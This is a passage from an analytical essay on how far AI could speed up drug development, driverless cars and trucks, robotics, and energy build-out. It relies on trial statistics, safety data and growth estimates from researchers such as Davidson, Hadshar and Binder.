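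If the phase 1 result holds up, raising that pass rate from 54 to 85 percent would still produce 57 percent more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, with everything else unchanged. The doubling in phase 2 has not shown up yet. Recursion, another AI drug company, reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Drugs developed without AI often fail in the same way, so these few cases are weak evidence.

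Isomorphic Labs shows how long the early stages can take even for a company with the best tools and plenty of money. It launched in November 2021 out of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts protein shapes and won its creators a Nobel Prize. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* (2026) reported that the company had not yet given a drug to anyone but hoped to start by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion of funding on 17 November, it still described its first programmes as heading towards trials.

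The companies that build general-purpose AI are no further along. OpenAI has worked with the start-up Retro Biosciences to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. In tests on cells in a dish, the redesigned proteins raised markers of that change more than 50-fold.

### What could make trials shorter

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a large trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed:

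patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread between patients / effect of the drug)²

If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs a quarter as many patients to show that it works. An effect as large as zasocitinib's would usually show up with about ten patients in each group. But companies still test such drugs on hundreds or thousands of people because they are also looking for rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. Very effective drugs need this safety testing as much as mediocre ones do, unless the disease is so bad that patients will accept the risk.

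Choosing the right patients also makes trials smaller. Suppose a drug helps only the quarter of patients who have a certain mutation, and improves their outcomes by half a standard deviation. A trial of those patients alone needs about 64 per group. A trial of everyone needs about 1,024 per group, because the average effect is a quarter as large. The company would have to screen around 512 people to find 128 with the mutation, still far fewer than the 2,048 it would have to enrol in a trial of everyone. Wong and colleagues found that programmes that selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a mutation, reached approval 10.3 percent of the time, against 5.5 percent for other programmes. Part of that difference may arise because companies have good biomarkers mainly for diseases they understand well. AI could find many more biomarkers in medical records and DNA.

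A surrogate measure is an early sign that doctors use in place of the outcome patients care about. In the 1990s doctors learned that drugs that cut the amount of HIV in the blood also kept people alive, and trials shrank from years to months. But a surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. AI will probably propose hundreds of surrogates, and researchers will have to check each important one against real outcomes at least once.

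Simulated patients can replace some real ones in clinical trials. A model trained on old trials predicts how each new patient would do on placebo, and researchers compare the prediction with what happened. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is r, the trial needs 1 − r² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. The European Medicines Agency accepted one such method in 2022. Simulating the effect of the new drug would reduce the number far more, but it requires a model that can already predict whether blocking the target helps, which the trial is meant to find out.

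Governments could also change the rules. In adaptive trials, researchers use early results to drop a weak dose or move straight from one phase to the next. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science* describes FDA research on proposals for such trials from as early as 2008, so regulators have had time to get used to them. In 2025 the FDA also announced a scheme to review a few priority drugs in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, which saves less than a year in a process that takes 13.5 years.

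Finding patients may take longer than any of the paperwork. Generate Biomedicines gave its asthma drug GB-0895 to the first phase 3 patient in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling the planned 1,572 people in the first half of 2028, so recruitment would take at least two years. AI could search health records for suitable patients and invite them within days, if hospitals and privacy laws allowed it. But if AI also led to ten times as many new asthma drugs, their developers would compete for the same patients.

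### Why the Covid-19 vaccines were so fast

Vaccines usually take many years to develop, and the fastest precedent is the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and two days later the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer got a dose on 16 March, Phase 3 trials began on 27 July, and the FDA allowed emergency use of the vaccine on 18 December.

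Designing the vaccine took two days out of about 340, so making design instant would have brought the vaccine forward by only two days. Development was fast for other reasons, the first of which was earlier work. Researchers had spent years studying how to get mRNA safely into the body, and they had learned from work on a related virus how to hold the vaccine's main protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

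Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next, because most drugs fail. In 2020 governments also helped speed up vaccines by paying for phases to overlap and for factories to make doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read the data as they came in. A government could do the same for other drugs, but with a 34 percent pass rate in phase 2, it would often pay for large trials and factories that turned out to be useless.

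The pandemic also sped up the trials because infections were common. In the phase 3 trial of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, 170 of about 43,000 participants had caught Covid-19 by November, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. That is 95 percent protection, an effect large enough to see without subtle statistics. If infections had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have taken years to collect 170 cases.

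Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Nine months is roughly the time from the first volunteer to emergency use, so two months would have meant approval in mid-May 2020. At that point Moderna had announced results for protective antibodies in eight people. Approving its vaccine then would have meant accepting antibodies as evidence of protection, or deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers to see whether they fell ill. In hindsight either would have saved many lives, but regulators didn't know that at the time, and they would have been giving a new kind of vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people.

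### Diseases that take years to show a result

Many of the diseases on Amodei's list develop over decades, whereas a Covid-19 infection becomes apparent within days. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein starts building up in the brain some 15 to 20 years before people lose their memory, and many researchers think treatment has to begin early. In 2014 American researchers began enrolling healthy older people with signs of this build-up in a prevention trial of the drug solanezumab. The 1,169 participants received the drug or a placebo for about four and a half years. The results came in 2023, nine years after the trial began, and showed that the drug had not slowed participants' cognitive decline.

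Enrolling more people can sometimes shorten a trial. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of people in their sixties by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2 percent a year. A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect this reliably. With 10,000 people that takes nearly five years, and with 50,000 it takes about eleven months. This works only if the drug protects people from the first day. If it prevents damage that would have killed them 15 years later, even a trial of a million people would show no benefit in its first year.

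Drugs against ageing would take the longest to test. Even if AI designed one tomorrow that let people live to 150, it would take 90 years to show that a 60-year-old who took it had reached that age. Amodei recognises this problem and thinks the most important missing tool may be a fast, reliable measure of ageing. Several "ageing clocks" already estimate a person's biological age from chemical signs in the body. Insilico reports that six of these clocks showed a fall in biological age in patients taking rentosertib. Nobody knows yet whether people whose estimated age falls after taking a drug live longer, and researchers can find out only by following them for years.

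## Driverless cars and trucks

Makers of driverless cars, like drug companies, have to show that a harm is rare, which takes a great deal of ordinary use. Driverless cars are also a good case for measuring how long AI takes to change a physical industry after a working demonstration, because the date of the demonstration is known.

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race across the Mojave Desert for vehicles without drivers. The best entry got a little over seven miles along a 142-mile course. DARPA tried again in October 2005, and this time five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. Progress after that was slower:

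| Date | What happened | Years since the 2005 race |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo | 4 |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a Google car | 10 |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix | 15 |
| Early 2023 | Waymo passes one million miles with nobody at the wheel | 17 |
| November 2025 | Waymo starts offering freeway rides to the public | 20 |
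| November 2026 | Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week | 21 |

The last figure comes from a company statement in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). So it took 15 years to go from the race to a taxi anyone in one city could hail, and six more to reach half a million rides a week.

Driverless cars have hardly changed driving as a whole. Waymo's total mileage rose by about 51 million miles between its March and June 2026 counts. At that rate, it accounts for about one in every 16,000 of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If Waymo doubled its annual mileage every year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in about 2037.

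### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars were in about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt, whoever was at fault. That is 82 percent fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have been in about 58.

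The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in those places, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, as they explain in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They also raise the human injury rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes in the US go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

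*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their crash rate per mile was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. They hardly ever rear-ended another car. In Austin their overall crash rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but they had driven very little there.

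The two analyses use very different injury crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's rate is for the busy streets where its taxis mostly drive and includes the correction for unreported crashes, while the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do 90 percent better than human drivers in Waymo's analysis and 76 percent better in the IIHS analysis. The right number is probably in between.

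About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. But airbags go off even in empty cars, and by Waymo's count, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down 82 percent. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems fair for city streets in places without much snow.

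### Trouble on the freeway

None of these figures covers freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It still runs on ordinary streets in 15 metropolitan areas, only five of which had freeway rides (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

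This was the second freeway pause of the year. The first came after seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed lanes on 18 May. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its cars and changed the software. It had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Another recall, of more than 3,000 cars, followed cases of Waymos driving into standing water (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

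These recalls are mostly software updates, which a car can download while it is parked. That helps little if the update is wrong, as the May problem shows. Waymo restarted freeway rides in late July, about ten weeks after the incident, but three months later real roadworks revealed that the fix was incomplete. Because the cars share a program, an error in it can also affect all of them, which is how seven cars could get the same thing wrong on one day.

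### Where the years went

Learning to handle rare events took much of the time spent developing driverless cars. If a dangerous situation comes up once in ten million miles, Waymo had about a 10 percent chance of meeting it in its first million driverless miles. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would meet it every two or three weeks. The problem is worse on freeways because so little happens on most miles. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

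More capable AI should help most here. A teenager can understand what traffic cones are for without seeing a hundred closed lanes, and a car that reasoned about strange scenes as well as she does would need far fewer examples. AI can also build better simulations. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their simulated car in the place of one of the drivers. It avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can only test situations that a person or program has included.

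Proving safety is harder to speed up. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a car does no worse, its maker needs about

3 / (1.2 deaths per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years. Waymo's present fleet of about 4,000 covers the distance in 15 months or so, but deaths do happen. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider, according to the Tucson newspaper report *Data* (2026). Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths with any confidence. Serious injuries are more common, so they give an answer sooner, much as a surrogate measure does in a drug trial.

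Waymo also changes its software as it accumulates miles. It pools results from all versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. This is reasonable, but it means that some of the 271 million miles were driven by software no longer in use. A company that let AI rewrite its software every week would have even less evidence about the version on the road.

Driverless car companies also need permission to operate. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles cleared Waymo for the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, but the company still needed a second agency's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that officials in some of the largest American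 cities remain reluctant because of traffic disruption and lost jobs. AI can fill in the forms, but approval still has to wait for evidence or votes.

Liability makes companies cautious even where the law allows driverless vehicles. When a human driver hits a cyclist, the driver's insurer usually pays and other drivers are unaffected. The company behind a driverless car may be liable for every crash its software causes, and one bad crash can put it out of business. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path; both programmes later ended. Advanced AI would reduce this risk indirectly by making the cars drive more safely.

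It does less for depots. Each new city needs parking, chargers, a strong enough grid connection and people to clean the cars.

### Why trucks came later

Driverless taxis arrived before driverless trucks, although many people expected the opposite. The roboticist Paxton (2026) points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that long-distance trucking looks easy to automate because a truck mostly follows a known route down a highway. In October 2016, a truck from the start-up Otto carried beer 120 miles across Colorado while its driver sat in the back of the cab. But Aurora, the leading American company, didn't begin regular deliveries without a driver until the spring of 2025, and by June 2026 its trucks had covered only 440,000 miles.

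Highways turned out to be a poor place to start using driverless vehicles. A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and needs about 160 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour, so its sensors have to identify a tyre on the road from much farther away than a city taxi's do. A driverless taxi can often stop where it is if its software can't interpret a situation, but a truck that stops on a freeway may cause a fatal crash.

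Small rules mattered too, such as the one requiring American truckers who stop on the shoulder to set out warning triangles, which an empty cab can't do. Federal regulators have now let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of safety groups and independent truckers, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Soon after Aurora's first driverless trips, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs. In July 2026 Paccar still had no plans to remove them, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

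At the end of October 2026, Aurora had just over 20 new driverless trucks built and about to join its fleet. Probably only dozens were in service across the country. Aurora expects 200 by the end of the year and 30,000 by 2030. The year-end target looks optimistic, because Aurora doesn't expect to reach 20 trucks a week until early December, and a steady climb to that rate would give about 150.

The United States had about 2.2 million heavy-truck driving jobs in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected that number to grow 4 percent by 2034. If Aurora meets its target and each of its trucks does the work of two people, it will replace fewer than 3 percent of those drivers.

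AI shortens some of Aurora's work. After a person drives a new route once, the company's software can draft most of the map. But Aurora (2026) reports that bad weather limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, and that the software release meant to fix much of this problem had to pass more than four million tests.

Evidence from the road will take longer to gather. If human truckers have a fatal crash about every 60 million miles, Aurora's trucks need to drive about 180 million miles without one to show that they do no worse. Twenty trucks that each drove 200,000 miles a year would take 45 years to cover that distance, while a thousand would take less than one. The quickest way to prove the trucks safe is therefore to put many of them on the road, which is a problem for regulators who want proof before they allow it.

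### China's cheaper taxis

Baidu, the Chinese search company, started working on driverless cars in 2013, four years after Google. It began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. By October 2025 it was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week. Baidu reached that number about three years after its first paid driverless rides, while Waymo took about four and a half years from its public opening.

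Cheaper cars are part of the reason. Baidu says its purpose-built taxi costs less than $30,000. Waymo doesn't publish its costs, but if one of its cars costs $150,000 and lasts five years, the car adds about $4.60 to the cost of each ride at the fleet's average of about 125 rides a week per car. A $30,000 car would add about 90 cents. Baidu needs the saving more because taxi drivers earn far less in Wuhan than in San Francisco, so replacing them saves less.

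Chinese companies also need permission city by city, usually starting with a person at the wheel, but some city governments have been eager to attract them. The companies publish much less about their crashes than American rules require, so outsiders couldn't repeat the IIHS study there. China may be moving faster partly because it requires less public proof of safety, but friendlier rules and cheaper cars seem to have saved only a year or two.

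### Will the next machine take twenty years?

Later driverless-car projects would probably take less time than the first ones, because much of the work only has to be done once. In 2005 nobody had a neural network that could reliably tell a pedestrian from a post, but a company starting today can build on such networks from its first week. It can also copy the simulators, the use of remote helpers and the practice of starting with a person on board. Waymo took 11 years to open in its first city, then added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that.

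As a rough guide, if powerful AI had cut the 15 years before the Phoenix service to three and left the next six unchanged, the whole sequence would have taken nine years instead of 21, which is 2.3 times as fast. This may overstate the speedup, since engineers spent some of those 15 years driving around to collect data.

The evidence is harder to reuse than the methods. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new places or for other companies, and Waymo had a good record on city streets but did less well at freeway roadworks. Each new kind of machine that works among the public will need its own record.

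How long it takes to prove a machine safe depends on whom it can hurt. The driverless tractors that harvested barley in England in 2017 didn't need 250 million miles of testing, because there was nobody in the field. Much the same is true of a robot behind a factory fence. For machines that work around people, it makes sense to start where mistakes do the least damage, as Waymo did with slow city streets, and to run enough machines to gather the evidence within months.

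## Robots, factories and energy supply

Many of the slow steps in other industries get shorter if people can run more machines at once. With 311 robotic laboratories, chemists could try all of GNoME's crystals in a year, and a thousand driverless trucks could build up a safety record in months instead of decades. But somebody has to build and power the laboratories and trucks, as well as fermentation tanks, battery plants and the data centres that AI runs on. If these remain slow to build, they will hold back most other industries. Building them faster would remove much of the waiting, although it wouldn't shorten a five-year drug trial.

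Some researchers expect that once robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, each new batch will help make the next, and production will grow at an increasing rate. They call this an industrial explosion. So far, robots can do only a small part of that work.

### What robots can do now

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot had worked on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot, Apollo 2 from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

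In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at what robots can do without a person controlling them. They found that robots already move around reliably in many places, but mostly handle objects well only where the task is simple and the surroundings don't change. Other results from 2026 fit this pattern. One comes from a Siemens factory, described in The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026), and another from Stanford's AI Index, which Ticong (2026) summarises in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*:

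| Task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading heavy cardboard boxes | Commercial warehouses | Over 99% |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | Company test | 99.4% |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | CATL battery factory | 99%, according to CATL |
| Sorting brackets into trays | Pilot at two car plants | 96% |
| Moving plastic boxes | Eight-hour trial at Siemens | Over 90% |
| Household tasks | Stanford AI Index | About 12% |

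A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time still needs somebody nearby on a production line. At the Siemens robot's pace of 60 moves an hour, it would fail about every 25 minutes. At 99.9 percent, it would fail about every 17 hours, and one person could look after dozens of robots. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 percent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. His colleague Carolina Parada says developers have to choose between very high accuracy at a few jobs and the ability to do many.

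Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can work 20 hours a day, but this only partly makes up for its slower speed. A 20-hour day equals 6.7 hours of human work at a third of human speed, and two hours at a tenth. Some robots are faster, such as Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items from warehouse shelves at close to human speed.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle for robots is transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that weren't in the training data. One company showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but never showed it using a different lock. A factory can avoid the problem by keeping everything in the same place, but a building site can't, so transfer matters a great deal if robots are supposed to build new factories.

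General-purpose language models may help with transfer because they already contain information about what most objects are for. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid by writing code. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The robot could move boxes onto a shelf only by pressing them between its palms.

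An earlier version of Astra briefly led a benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that its lead came mainly from tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and that it struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it also stopped for seconds at a time to work out its next move.

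Some of these weaknesses may disappear quickly. In one experiment with real robot arms, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. DeepMind's July 2026 model could unscrew a light bulb 92 percent of the time but screw one in only 36 percent, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. DeepMind says the November version succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task.

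Adoption is slower. Mercedes-Benz was testing an Apollo robot in Berlin in March 2025 (Autocar, *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars*, 2025), and 20 months later the company was still running a pilot.

### How many robots there are, and what they cost

Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and had about 4.7 million in use. Most of these are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Humanoids are much rarer, with roughly 13,000 shipped in 2025. The American company Figure now makes about one an hour, or 8,760 a year if the line never stopped. Carmakers, by comparison, produce around 90 million vehicles a year.

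The price of humanoid robots is less of an obstacle than their ability. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and 1X charges $20,000 for its household robot, while Figure's latest costs about $130,000. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, at human speed, in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would do $150 worth of work a day and pay for itself in 200 days. Most factory owners would still welcome that if the robot could do the job alone.

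### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, set out the best-known version of the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect an industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but making millions of copies of a perfect robot would take years.

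They expect people to do most of the physical work at first, with AI telling them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them as they go, while it also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, based on three rough estimates:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | 2 times |
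| Average firms become as well run as the best | 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 times |
| Combined | 12 times, which they round to 10 |

The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms do better partly because they have better workers and machines, so the estimates overlap. Twice as many workers also won't make twice as much steel in a mill whose furnaces are already at capacity. The forum version, *The industrial explosion*, says the gain could come within a few years, but most heavy industry would need new equipment first. Even doubling output from the same factories would be remarkable, though, and it wouldn't require better robots.

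In the next stage, robots replace the workers. One factory might make motors, another chips, and a third the machines that both use. Together they could make more of everything they contain and build more factories, without any single robot having to build a copy of itself. Many early robots might look human because existing equipment suits human hands, but designers would later stop requiring a human shape.

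The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly. A population of bacteria can double in hours, while a population of elephants takes many years. This stage is much more speculative than the others, because nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind and bacteria can't make complex products such as lorries.

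### How fast could robots double?

If a stock doubles every T years, the time it takes to grow N-fold is

time = T × log₂ N

A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 × T:

| Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 6 years (industrial robots recently) | 40 years |
| 2 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 2 weeks | 3 months |

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that robots and their factories could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

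One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This calculation leaves out human labour, which is about half the cost of making equipment. According to the estimate, running factories day and night would probably more than make up for this. Better management by AI might then make production two to four times faster, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

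The other method compares what a robot earns with what it costs. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so it could pay for a $100,000 copy of itself in five months. But that price depends on somebody else having built the robot factory and being able to spread its cost over about ten years. An economy that doubled every year would have to recover that cost about ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years for this reason, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. They rightly trust this method less, because wages are a poor measure of what robots would earn once millions of them were competing for the same jobs.

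The appendix ends with a somewhat slower estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades", which seems a fairer summary of such rough calculations.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and they guess one to five doublings for robots. If robot costs halve every three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The stock of robots would then grow a thousandfold in about 5.4 years, instead of the ten years it would take at a constant rate.

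The pattern can't continue forever, since the stock would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit, suggesting that machines might eventually double in days or weeks because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines. Extending the cost curves is no more reliable, since the most aggressive version in the paper gives a doubling time of less than a second.

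### Counting the whole supply chain

A robot factory needs steel, chips, cranes and power stations, and each of those needs inputs of its own. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. He adds robots and computers to replace the workers, then calculates how fast the system could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself.

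*The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates a growth rate of about 0.79 a year with factories running almost nonstop, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.79, or about 10.5 months. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lowers the rate to 0.68 by accounting, industry by industry, for the time it takes to build factories, since equipment can't be used until they are ready. The doubling time is then about a year, or 20 months if people consumed half of the output. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically.

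Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no workers. Binder's calculation removes the shortage of workers but otherwise keeps the technology of 2017. It therefore estimates what full automation would allow, without predicting when it will arrive. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

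Binder also models the transition from today's economy, which makes far too many consumer goods, such as sofas, and too few machine tools for rapid growth. In this model, even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would compete for machinery and builders.

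He answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works if most people can learn the remaining task in a few weeks, as with tidying cables, but not if it takes ten years to learn and only a few hundred people can do it.

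### A solar farm that doubles in weeks

Energy would limit growth sooner than most other constraints. A solar panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make, and so enough to make another. This energy payback time is about a year for today's large solar farms. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* examines how short it could get, using known physics and a lot of robot labour.

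Most of a normal solar panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Panels don't need to last that long in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers spread over soil, which robots roll out and staple to the ground. The layers that absorb light are perovskites, crystals that work when far thinner than a hair. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it delivers 40 watts on average, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

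The rest of the system takes longer to pay back. It needs batteries for the night, equipment to raise the voltage, and aluminium power lines. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, the payback time comes to 10.4 days. The fastest possible doubling time is then

ln 2 × 10.4 days = 7.2 days

Including the energy needed to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and including production delays raises it to 16. The figures for Binder's four designs range from 9 to 23 days.

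These are limits on how fast the system could grow, not forecasts, and some of the parts don't exist yet. The battery relies on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Supplying 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of film, an area the size of Sweden, and robots would have to replace all of it every year. That might be acceptable during explosive growth, but it would be a strange way to run an ordinary power grid.

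Minerals are a more immediate problem than Binder's comparison with world reserves suggests. An 18-terawatt system needs about 16 million tonnes of copper, which is less than a year of world mining. It also needs 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are about four times that, but companies produce only around 33,000 tonnes a year, so the first system would use nearly 50 years of output. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater if necessary, but somebody would have to build that industry before the panels could double.

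Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive copper would barely slow growth. Oil is an exception, since building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what remains. But mines take a long time to open. Recent ones took nearly 18 years on average from discovery to production, according to S&P Global, and much of that time went on exploration, permits and finance. Robots would dig faster, but they would probably help less with those other steps.

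### What data centres show about building power

Data centres show how fast energy supply can grow when buyers can spend heavily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and the International Energy Agency expected that to more than double by 2030. If more spending could easily speed up energy supply, new power would now be arriving quickly.

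For the most part, it doesn't. These are typical waits in the United States in 2024 and 2025. The figure for turbines comes from notes on a podcast, Moonshots' *Unlocking AGI* (2025), so it is less reliable than the others:

| Step | Typical wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years | Studies, permits and new lines |
| Getting a large gas turbine | About 4.5 years | Few manufacturers, with full order books |
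| Getting a large transformer | About 2.5 years | Special steel and skilled winding |
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years | Construction |

Some of these waits overlap, but a company that needs all four can't finish until the slowest one ends. Turbine manufacturers are also wary of building new factories, because the last boom in orders ended in a collapse in the early 2000s.

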